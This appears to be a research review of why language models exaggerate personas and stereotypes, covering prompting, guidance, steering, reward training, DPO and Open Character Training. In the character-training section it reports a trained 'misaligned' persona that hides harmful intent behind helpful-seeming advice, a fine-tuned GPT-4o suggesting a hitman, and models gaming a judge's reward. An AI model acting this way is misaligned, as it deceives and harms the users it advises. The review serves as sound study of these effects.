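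Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, looked for the same bias in six models from 2023 and 2024. They asked each model where the Democratic and Republican parties stood on ten policy questions, for example on a scale from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7). They compared the answers with where real Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves, and did the same with a questionnaire about moral values. Their measure of exaggeration, γ, comes from this equation:

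predicted average = (1 + γ) × party's true average − γ × other party's true average

Subtracting the other party's true average from both sides shows that 1 + γ equals the exaggeration ratio k when the other party is the norm.

| Who made the estimate | k, policy questions | k, moral values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.66 | 1.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.66 | 1.45 |
| GPT-4 | 1.89 | 1.60 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 1.86 | 1.02 |
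| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 1.76 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.59 | 0.67 |
| People | 1.44 | – |

On average, all six models exaggerated the parties' policy differences more than people did, though the results varied widely between questions. Some of the measured exaggeration may reflect a real difference, because the question was about the party but the baseline came from its voters, and a party's politicians can be further from the center than its voters. But people answered the same question, so this doesn't easily explain why the models' estimates were more extreme than theirs.

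It is less clear that representativeness caused the exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues tested this by dividing each error by R − 1, with R calculated for the two most distinctive answers, and counted a positive result as evidence of the bias. But R is above 1 for those answers by construction, so the result is positive whenever a model exaggerates, whatever the reason. A better test would be whether models exaggerate more on questions where R is higher. Bordalo and colleagues found that pattern in people's beliefs about the two parties.

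Jeoung and colleagues also tried warning the models about the bias. On the policy questions, this cut their measure of GPT-4's stereotyping from 115 to 27 but raised Llama 3's from 11 to 17. Even the reductions are hard to interpret, because a warning about stereotypes may simply make a model's answers more moderate.

Models may also show this bias more when they describe a group than when they speak as one of its members. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and a Llama model either answered an association task in persona or predicted how a group would answer it. A classifier then guessed the group from the answers. The classifier did little better than chance in most domains when the models answered in persona. But it was right more than 90 percent of the time in several domains when GPT-4o mini predicted a group's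 answers, far more often than with real people's answers.

Models still exaggerate when they speak in persona, though. In the study by Bang and colleagues, simulated partisans were too far apart even when answering for themselves. Models also exaggerate differences on issues that don't really divide people. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in simulated answers. That fits the theory, in which stereotypes distort most when groups are similar, although the figure would also rise if simulated answers varied less within each group.

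*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* found that longer descriptions brought personas closer together in several models. This fits the theory poorly, because if a model overweighted every distinctive detail, longer descriptions should push personas further apart. Overweighting may be strongest when a prompt names one group with an obvious opposite, as "Republican" does. Most of the direct evidence comes from politics, where people exaggerate too, but Bordalo and colleagues note that many studies have found people's beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate.

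### Parody and outsiders' descriptions in the training text

A model can learn about Hemingway from his novels and from parodies, contest entries, reviews and jokes about his short sentences. Text about a fictional character also includes fan fiction, and much of the text about a social group comes from outsiders. If these sources exaggerate a trait, a model that predicts them accurately will exaggerate it too.

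The wording of the prompt could matter more than the amount of parody in the training data. Suppose most novelists use some marker once per thousand words, Hemingway uses it twice, and his parodists use it six times. If a tenth of the "Hemingway" text in the training data is parody, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, so k is 1.4. But imitations are often labeled "in the style of Hemingway", and his novels aren't. If nine in ten passages that follow this phrase are parodies, the average becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6, and k rises to 4.6. The model would then exaggerate because it is accurately continuing the kind of document that the prompt resembles.

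This explanation makes predictions that overweighting doesn't. Models should exaggerate famous, often-parodied people more than private ones, and should exaggerate more when the prompt gives only a name than when it includes the person's own writing. They could also reproduce traits that the target never had. Jeoung and colleagues point out that some stereotypes come from propaganda or misinformation rather than from real differences, and overweighting real differences would not produce those stereotypes.

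The evidence so far is indirect and mixed. Gemma and Llama overused "ain't" and underused habitual "be", as one would expect if they had learned African American English partly from outsiders' attempts to write it. The association experiment also fits, because other people's descriptions of a group may be more distinctive than anything its members say. But that experiment varied the question rather than the training text. GPT-4o's imitation of Hemingway is weak evidence against the prediction. Its sentences were even shorter, by less than a word on average, when the prompt included an excerpt from his novel than when it gave only his name.

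A researcher could isolate the effect of the parodies by pre-training two copies of a small model on the same text, with the parodies removed for one copy, and comparing the two models' values of k on the same markers.

### Showing the style in every reply

Someone who asks for a letter in the style of Jane Austen will probably be disappointed by a paragraph that anyone could have written, even though Austen wrote such paragraphs. A request for a style implies that the style should be visible. A model trained to follow instructions may therefore skip the ordinary replies that a real person would often give.

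A model can exaggerate a persona just by leaving out ordinary messages. For example, a woman might have five mannerisms that nobody else has, each appearing independently in 20 percent of her messages. Then 33 percent of her messages (0.8 to the fifth power) would contain none of them. A model that never writes one of those plain messages, but otherwise copies her perfectly, would use each mannerism in 30 percent of its messages (0.20 / 0.67), for a k of 1.5. No single message would look wrong to her friends. The effect is stronger for people with fewer mannerisms. If she had only one, the model would use it in every message, for a k of 5.

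The results from X fit this account, because models given a user's tweets took sides far more often than people did. Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how developers train models rather than to prompt design. But their comparison can't rule out the prompt as a cause. Both versions asked the model to reply as a particular user, so both gave it a reason to make that user recognizable. The versions differed in how much information they gave about the user. A more direct test would be to tell the model how often the person uses each marker, or ask for a month of ordinary messages instead of one, and see whether k falls.

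An implied demand for visible style can't fully explain how models imitate personas, since they also leave out features that would be easy to show. For example, most of the models that continued Caragiale's novel used no French. Training on human ratings may also contribute to the demand, if raters prefer replies whose persona is easy to recognize.

### Temperature, guidance and steering

Software can change a model's probabilities before drawing the next token. The most familiar setting for this is temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At a temperature near 0, the software picks the most likely token every time.

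Low temperature favors typical output over distinctive output. If a persona prompt gives a catchphrase a 30 percent chance of opening a reply and a plain opening the other 70 percent, then at T = 0.5 the catchphrase's chance falls to 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or 16 percent. Near T = 0 the catchphrase disappears, because only the likeliest options become more common. Low temperature can therefore make a persona repetitive and exaggerate a marker that already appears more often than not, but it suppresses most occasional quirks.

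Classifier-free guidance favors what is distinctive. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it from image generators, which use it to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token x twice, once with the persona prompt and once without it. The software then draws from

new probability ∝ P(x) × [P(x given persona) / P(x)]^w

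The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. When the weight w is 0, the persona has no effect. A weight of 1 is equivalent to ordinary prompting, and any higher weight overemphasizes the persona.

A marker might have a probability of 5 percent without the persona and 30 percent with it. At w = 2, using the marker has a weight of 0.05 × (0.30 / 0.05)² = 1.80, and not using it has a weight of 0.95 × (0.70 / 0.95)² = 0.52. The new probability of using the marker is 1.80 / 2.32, or about 78 percent. If the target's true rate was 30 percent, k is (78 − 5) / (30 − 5) = 2.9.

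The next table compares that marker with a habit the persona shares with everyone else.

| Marker | Without persona | With persona | With persona, T = 0.5 | With persona, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive catchphrase | 5% | 30% | 16% | 78% |
| Shared habit | 60% | 60% | 69% | 60% |

Guidance has the same mathematical form as the distorted beliefs in Bordalo and colleagues' model. If the probabilities without the persona serve as the comparison group, w equals 1 + θ. A person with θ = 1 who guesses that 38 percent of Irish people have red hair is making the same calculation as software with w = 2.

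Guidance can also make an imitation more accurate. If the target's true rate for a marker is 55 percent, ordinary prompting's 30 percent is too low, and a weight of 1.5 corrects it almost exactly. But guidance amplifies whatever difference the model has learned, including mistakes. If the prompt makes a marker rarer when it should be more common, guidance makes it rarer still.

Very rare words need special care because weighting can make them very likely. If a word's probability is 0.001 percent without the persona and 0.1 percent with it, a weight of 3 raises it to about 91 percent. To prevent this, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a threshold that keeps the software from choosing tokens that are too unlikely under ordinary prompting.

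People may like the results of strong guidance. Sanchez and colleagues tested it on GPT4All, a small chatbot from 2023, using instructions such as "write a sad response." When asked to explain a data-privacy scandal enthusiastically, the chatbot didn't follow the instruction under ordinary prompting, but with a guidance weight of 5 it began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes on which replies followed the instructions better. Guidance did best at a weight of 3, when voters preferred it to ordinary prompting 75 percent of the time. Replies didn't become less relevant to the user's question until the weight reached 4.

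At the voters' favorite weight of 3, the catchphrase in the table would appear 97 percent of the time. The voters judged whether a reply followed its instruction, not whether a sad person would really write that way, so the experiment can't show whether they were choosing caricatures. A chatbot that often ignores its instructions may need a strong push just to reach a k of 1.

Guidance is an unlikely explanation for the exaggeration that researchers have found in ordinary chatbots, because chat systems don't need it and it nearly doubles computation by running the model twice for each token. But it shows that a model with an accurate picture of its target can still produce a caricature if the software changes how each token is sampled.

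Activation steering works inside the model instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in these numbers that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, and discarded any text that failed to do so or was incoherent. Subtracting the average activations of one set from those of the other gave a direction for the trait. They then added this direction while the model wrote:

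new activations = old activations + c × typical size of the activations × direction

The direction has a length of 1, so c = 0.1 shifts the activations by a tenth of their typical size.

In the open model OLMo-3, usable directions existed after 0.22 percent of pre-training, and they could still steer the finished chatbot. The evil direction reached nearly its full strength early, while the humor direction had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil comes first because it is common online and simple to portray. If that is right, a model may learn to imitate a stock villain before it learns much about how cruel people really talk, but the experiment didn't compare stock villains with realistic cruelty.

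The steering strength, c, is as arbitrary as a guidance weight. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose values of c that kept the text coherent, and had another model score how much of the trait appeared. Coherent text can still be exaggerated, and no value of c guarantees a k of 1. To find the right strength, one would have to count markers at several settings and compare the counts with those of a real target.

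### Feedback and fading in long conversations

In a long conversation, the model's own replies accumulate below the persona prompt. The model continues from all of this text, so its earlier replies become evidence about how the persona speaks. If a model playing a pirate has ended two replies with "Arr!", it is reasonable to predict that the next will end the same way.

Feedback from a model's earlier replies doesn't by itself make every persona more extreme. For example, a prompt might have the same influence as ten earlier replies, three of them containing "Arr!", and the model might use the word at the rate it has appeared so far. The first reply then has a 30 percent chance of containing it. If it does, the rate becomes 4 in 11, or 36 percent. Otherwise it becomes 3 in 11, or 27 percent. Weighted by their chances, these average exactly 30 percent. Some conversations will settle on a high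 rate and others on a low one, depending on their early replies, but the average across many conversations will stay at 30 percent.

Feedback can gradually build a small bias in each reply into an exaggeration or a shortfall. If the model uses "Arr!" 20 percent more often than it appears in the record, its average share of the record climbs to nearly half after a hundred replies, compared with about 19 percent if the model uses it 20 percent less often.

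Some evidence suggests that behavior persists from one reply to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied refusals, flattery and factual errors in conversations made up of many separate questions. On one set of questions that models should refuse, three open models refused 90 percent of the time after refusing the previous question, but 33 percent of the time after answering it. Simhi and colleagues measured persistence by adding the chance that a behavior continues to the chance that its absence continues. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference, and it averaged 1.31.

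Part of that persistence may come from the questions themselves. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so a question that deserved a refusal often followed another that did too. Shuffling the questions weakened the effect, but we would expect that whether the earlier replies or the similarity of the questions caused it. Simhi and colleagues also didn't measure personas or style.

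There is better evidence that models' own habits grow stronger during a conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began much like those of other models but moved steadily toward a style of its own. This also happened when both copies had neutral roles, so the debate roles weren't responsible. When different models debated, some drew their partners toward their own style. For example, Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

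Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier Anthropic finding about conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90 percent of them, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to strings of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown, much like the 20 percent bias in the pirate example. The copies had no assigned persona, so the result concerns the model's default character.

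Assigned personas tend to fade over long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe, in others. The researchers used a program to find word patterns, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston, that distinguished the character's replies from the model's default ones. By the final round, the replies contained 41 percent fewer of these patterns. The characters faded more when the user wanted help with tasks than in interviews, and less in larger models.

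Unpleasant personas fade too. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed a sarcastic persona and a cold one over 100 turns. The sarcastic persona became much milder in a DeepSeek model and a GPT model but was more stable in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cold persona became warmer in all three models.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several possible reasons for persona drift. As a conversation grows, the prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model works from. A 200-word prompt makes up half of the text after one 200-word reply, but only about 1 percent after a hundred of them. Models may also lack a way to keep attending to an instruction when other text competes with it. Training that rewards agreeable answers may also pull a cold or sarcastic persona back toward friendliness.

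Fading could make an imitation more accurate. If a persona starts with a k of 2, measured with the default character as the norm, and fades toward that character, it passes through 1 on the way to 0. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no sign of this improvement in the characters' personalities. The characters' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the values established for them and toward the default. It is less clear whether the word patterns became more accurate, because the program compared each character with the default replies and not with the original dialogue. If the models said "Magnificent" more often than Gaston does in the original, using it less could have improved the likeness.

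Further training can reverse the trend. In *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, models trained on particular speakers often became easier to recognize as those speakers later in a simulation. The study links this to the training examples, which included earlier dialogue. A simulation starts with little dialogue but comes to resemble those examples as it continues. Models given only a prompt drifted more, and less predictably.

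The default character can also drift. Lu and colleagues tracked models' activations during simulated conversations and found that the models stayed close to their usual assistant character when the subject was coding or writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about philosophy, even though no one had asked for another persona.

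## How training on a character copies or amplifies its markers

A persona prompt affects a model only while it is in the conversation, so developers who want a lasting character train the model instead. Training on the target's own writing rewards the model for using each marker as often as the target does. If the model is trained on a judge's scores instead, it is rewarded for whatever the judge prefers, no matter how often that appears.

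### Learning from an author's books

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained eight small models with the GPT-2 design from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens of one author's books. The eight authors included Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. The researchers held back one book per author and measured how well every model predicted it. They did this ten times with different random selections, and each time the model trained on a book's author predicted that book better than the other seven did.

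They then repeated the experiment with most of the information removed. In one version they replaced every content word with a placeholder, leaving only function words such as "of" and "but". In another they kept the content words and hid the function words, and in a third they replaced each word with its part of speech.

| What the models learned from | Authors whose model reliably recognized their work |
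|---|---|
| Full text | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 |
| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 |

Function words are the habitual markers that identified Quiller-Couch and Caragiale's successors. For most authors, a model trained on their books learns something about how they use these words, even when it has nothing else to learn from. The models trained on full text also distinguished a successor from the original author. The fifteenth *Oz* book first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name, but scholars now credit Ruth Plumly Thompson, and the model trained on Thompson's books predicted it better than the model trained on Baum's.

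These tests measured how well the models predict text, not how they write, so they don't give a k for any marker. A model can predict Austen better than the seven other models do and still underuse her favorite words. The models also had an advantage over a chatbot, because each was trained on only one author and had no patterns from other writers to lose.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether training can replace a chatbot's habits with an author's. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of their style and an outline of the passage's content.

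The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. They left the original version of the test passage out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage. The table gives the estimated chance that a reader chose the model's excerpt.

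| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than win rates. For trained writers judging style, the ratio rose from 0.16 to 8.16 with fine-tuning. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the person, so 8.16 means the model won 74 percent of the time, not eight times out of nine. The reversal is still large, and 29 of the 30 fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers.

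Readers' comments suggest how fine-tuning changed the imitations. Junot Díaz mixes Spanish, slang and profanity. When Gemini imitated him from a prompt, it left out some of the most obvious features of his style and added clichés, such as describing guilt as "a suffocating blanket of remorse". One reader pointed out that it never swore. The fine-tuned model mixed languages as Díaz does, and did so for jokes. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

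Readers' preferences don't rule out exaggeration, though. One reader called a fine-tuned imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte "heavily stylized" and still preferred it to the human imitation. A slightly exaggerated likeness may look more faithful than an accurate one, as it did with faces. Readers were also comparing the models with human imitators, who may well have captured too little of the author's style. GPT-4o also corrected the grammar and "awkward construction" of the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone read them, which could have removed some of the author's oddities along with the model's mistakes.

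Automated tests of fine-tuned models can also miss exaggeration. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, fine-tuned models on novelists including Dickens, Austen and Melville, and checked the output partly with a classifier trained on real sentences. A classifier can accept an exaggerated imitation as easily as an exact match. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning raised automated scores for stylistic similarity from 0.08–0.30 to 0.97–1.00. Because the scale ends at 1, it can't show when an imitation goes too far.

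### How a small reward becomes a large habit

As in the example of the judge that prefers slang, the optimum of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a verbal habit appears in 1 percent of a model's outputs, and the judge scores those outputs 0.5 points higher than the rest. Training at β = 0.1 multiplies the habit's weight by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148, which raises it from 0.01 to 1.48. All other outputs keep a combined weight of 0.99, so the habit's share rises to 1.48 / 2.47, or about 60 percent.

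Whether 60 percent is an exaggeration depends on the target. Suppose the real person shows the habit in 5 percent of messages, and the starting model's 1 percent is the norm. Different rewards would then give the following results.

| Extra reward for the habit | Share of outputs after training | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.42 |
| 0.165 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14.7 |

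The model matches the real person only if the judge's extra reward for the habit is about 0.165. A slightly lower reward leaves the model short of the target, and a slightly higher one produces a caricature. The right value depends on β, the starting model and the person.

The example assumes that the extra reward is the same in every context, that outputs with and without the habit otherwise score equally well, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training often stops earlier, and a habit that appears in only 1 percent of outputs may come up too rarely during training for the judge to reward it much. Both would make the increase smaller. But the example counts only whether the habit appears in an output. If the judge gave 0.5 points for every use, and uses occurred independently, the average number of uses per output would rise from 0.01 to about 1.5.

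A judge could prevent this by rewarding the right frequency of a habit instead of the habit itself. But it would have to look at many outputs together, because a single message can't show whether a habit appears in 5 percent of messages or 60 percent.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue human conversations, using scores from a small Qwen model as the reward. This judge's preferences didn't match how people talk, and the replies became implausibly long, excessively polite and full of repeated affirmations. Some copied earlier turns word for word. When the researchers added filters and a reward based on length, the models found other ways to raise their scores. The same tricks worked less well when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge, but the researchers considered it too expensive to use in training. A better judge would therefore probably have reduced these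 habits.

### Copying three headings or preferring them to two

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) compared imitation and preference training more directly, using a small Llama model that put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its answers. They trained some copies of the model to imitate answers with a fixed number of headings. They trained others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO trains directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model.

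| Training | Average number of headings afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Copy answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Copy answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Copy answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

One model was trained on pairs of answers in which three headings were preferred to two. No training answer had more than three headings, but the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs taught it to prefer more headings but included no example of too many. Adding pairs in which three headings were preferred to four might have prevented this.

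Copying came much closer in two of the three cases. With the untrained model as the norm, the copies trained on two and three headings have k values of 0.77 and 0.52, so they moved toward the examples without reaching them. But the copy trained on nine headings produced an average of almost 25, a k of about 6, so learning from examples doesn't guarantee an accurate imitation. Training rewards the model for predicting each token with the right frequency when the preceding text comes from the examples. When the model writes its own text, an early heading can make the next one more likely, and the answer may continue past the point where the examples ended. A few answers with very many headings could also account for most of the average.

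Going beyond the training examples is useful for many skills, but it can give a persona too much of a trait. Geng and colleagues improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it to prefer weak models' answers to even weaker ones, although training it to copy the better of those answers made it worse. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found a similar benefit in mathematical reasoning, where more accuracy is always better.

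### How Open Character Training works

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their chatbots to have particular traits, but they haven't published the full method. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) released the first open version of this training and used it to give each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) 11 personas in turn.

Eight personas are manners of speaking: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values. One is loving, one puts humanity's flourishing first, and one is "misaligned", meaning it hides harmful intentions behind helpful-sounding advice.

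The researchers first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous persona, for example, says that it finds ways to bring levity even to serious topics. The researchers also collected general questions and questions chosen to bring out the traits.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered these questions in character. Its prompt contained the written traits and described a deep desire to express them. The researchers also began its private reasoning with a sentence about making sure the response matched its traits. The small model answered the same questions without a persona.

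The researchers paired those answers for DPO, with the in-character answer preferred and the plain one rejected. They set β to 0.1 and added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, plus a small reward for copying the in-character answers directly.

In the last stage, the small model wrote its own training data. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten requests for self-reflection, such as writing a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on all 12,000 texts, hoping to fill in details of the character that the written traits had left out, though they didn't establish exactly why the stage helps.

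To see what had changed, the researchers gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge then read the answer and decided which trait the model had picked. The researchers didn't ask the models to describe themselves because such descriptions often don't match behavior. They used about 150 traits and 25,000 answers to calculate Elo scores, the kind of rating used for chess players, for how strongly each model favored each trait.

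Character training raised the scores of the intended traits and lowered those of opposing ones, even though the written statements described only what the persona should be like. The models' preferences also became stronger overall. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving persona.

The test records which of two traits a model chooses, not how heavily the model expresses it, so a stronger preference for a trait does not necessarily mean that the model exaggerates it. A model that makes one dry joke and a model that makes ten could both count as choosing "humorous".

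### Where exaggeration could enter

The written traits usually describe what a character does without specifying how often. A person who can find humor in serious subjects may do so once a week, while a model that follows the description literally will joke about every serious subject. Some descriptions explicitly call for excessive behavior, such as the remorseful persona constantly seeking reassurance and the sycophantic one always agreeing.

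GLM 4.5 Air can add more exaggeration because its prompt urges it to express the traits, which can lead it to show them in every answer. The small model then learns from these answers as if they were the character's normal speech. If GLM's answers have a k of 2 for some marker and the small model copies them perfectly, its k is also 2. If the small model moves only halfway from the norm to GLM's level, its k is 1, and the imitation is accurate because the two errors cancel.

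DPO could push the model further, because it rewards the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The headings experiment shows how far a model can go beyond its examples when the two answers always differ in the same way. In character training, the preferred answer always has more of the persona than the rejected one. The penalty and the reward for direct copying probably limit this effect, but Maiya and colleagues didn't count markers in GLM's answers and the trained model's to check whether the student used more of them than its teacher.

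The two responses in each pair also differ in ways unrelated to the persona, because different models wrote them. If GLM uses more dashes than Llama, DPO rewards dashes along with sarcasm. That would give all 11 personas the same habit without exaggerating any persona's own traits.

Training data for real people can have the same problem. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Task Role-Playing Agent Capable of Imitating Character Linguistic Styles*, trained a model to imitate more than a thousand real people, using in-character answers that prompted GPT-4 models had written. For 485 of these people, the prompts included three to ten quotations. For another 947, the researchers had no quotations and used those of someone similar.

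Famous quotations are a poor sample of how anyone normally talks because they are selected for being distinctive. When GPT-4o imitated the quotations directly, the researchers found the results too generic, so they had it first plan how to work the character's style into an ordinary answer, for example by connecting something in a quotation to something in a story. This made the style more visible in tasks such as product descriptions, where the real person might have written plainly. The researchers had good reason to want more style, but they had no ordinary writing by these people to show how much was enough.

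### Less exaggerated than prompts and steering

Despite these opportunities for exaggeration, Maiya and colleagues report that their trained models sounded less exaggerated than those produced by three other methods: giving the small model the written traits in a prompt, steering its activations, and stopping after DPO, before training on the self-written data. GLM 4.5 Air judged which of two in-character answers was more coherent. The table shows how often it chose the fully trained model's answer.

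| Fully trained model compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| DPO stage only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

For example, when a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the steered sarcastic model replied in capital letters and strings of hyphenated words that soon stopped making sense. The trained model made fun of the user's research and pointed out that doctors get paid either way.

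The researchers noticed that Gemma, when prompted, exaggerated the personas less than Llama or Qwen did, and they think this is why prompting worked almost as well as training for Gemma. If they are right, the judge was partly penalizing exaggeration, and prompting led to more exaggeration than training did in Llama and Qwen. That would count against the idea that training on a character must amplify it.

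But coherent answers aren't necessarily accurate, and the comparison has three weaknesses. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the examples that the trained models learned from, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also set the steering strength by hand, at values from 0.7 for Llama to 525 for Gemma, and weaker steering might have produced answers that seemed less exaggerated. Finally, the trained models learned from GLM, a larger model that was following a persona prompt. Their answers may be more restrained because GLM plays a role better than a small model does, not because training is better than prompting. Comparing them with GLM's own in-character answers would help separate these explanations.

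The evidence on realism is more anecdotal. When a user who had had enough of her husband asked for advice, a GPT-4o model that other researchers had trained on insecure code suggested hiring a hitman. The misaligned Llama instead asked leading questions that encouraged her to see the marriage as suffocating. This response is more believable than a cartoon villain's, but the model may have been subtle because the traits written for its persona included giving advice that seems helpful but causes harm in ways that are hard to notice.

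Other examples are more exaggerated. When a user asked the remorseful Llama which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the fully trained version apologized three times in about 180 words, more than even most timid people would for wanting to meet Leonardo da Vinci. The version that had only the DPO stage apologized twice in about 100 words, so the last stage lengthened the answer without making the apologies more frequent.

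There is no real remorseful assistant to compare it with, though, so k is as hard to define here as it was for the invented blogger Amina. GLM's in-character answers could serve as the target instead, which would show whether the training amplified its examples but not whether those examples were realistic.

Trained personas were also harder to remove. The researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, then used a classifier to guess the persona from the answer. On average, the classifier was most accurate with the trained models. The researchers take this as a sign that the character had become the model's normal behavior. But a classifier also does better when a persona is more obvious, so a caricature would score well too.

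### Whether automated judges reward obvious markers

Suppose a judge scores a reply by how strongly it points to the persona, using the logarithm of P(reply given persona) / P(reply) as the reward. If training starts from a model that already imitates the persona accurately, the optimum is

new probability ∝ P(reply given persona) × [P(reply given persona) / P(reply)]^(1/β)

This is the same formula as for guidance and for distorted beliefs about red-haired Irish people, with 1/β in place of θ. At β = 1, the catchphrase would rise from 30 to 78 percent, as it did with guidance, and at β = 0.1 it would appear in practically every reply. Even if the judge were right each time that the reply with the catchphrase is easier to recognize, training on its scores would still turn an accurate model into a caricature.

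It is less clear whether real judges behave like this. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a line of dialogue from a novel, screenplay or educational video, along with the line before it, and asked who was speaking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8 percent of the time. Twenty students averaged 90.8 percent, though their questions were ones that another strong model had confidently got wrong. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary dialogue, because the benchmark excludes questions that a Qwen model could answer easily.

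In one exchange, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and Ron tells him that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini gave Ron only a 10 percent chance of being the speaker and Hermione 75 percent, on the grounds that the reply was too measured for Ron's "typically more reactive style". A judge that reasons like this would mark down a model for accurately writing Ron in a calm moment, and might give a higher score to one that made him lose his temper.

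Zhou and colleagues suspect that model judges generally rely too much on speaking style and too little on context. They base this on case studies, and they tested whether judges could identify a speaker, not which portrayal the judges preferred. Two models that a company had fine-tuned for role-play were worse at identifying speakers than the models they came from.

*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how model judges differ from people and from one another, includes an example in which training on the model judges' majority preference would have weakened a persona rather than exaggerated it. A user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi. One reply plays along and calls the user "young Padawan", while the other explains that it is an AI called "Obi". Of 21 model judges, 12 preferred the reply that broke character, although 18 rated the role-play as more creative and none rated it as less creative. Six of the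 seven people preferred the role-play, and the seventh chose neither. This is a single case, and a judge with clear instructions to reward role-play might have decided differently.

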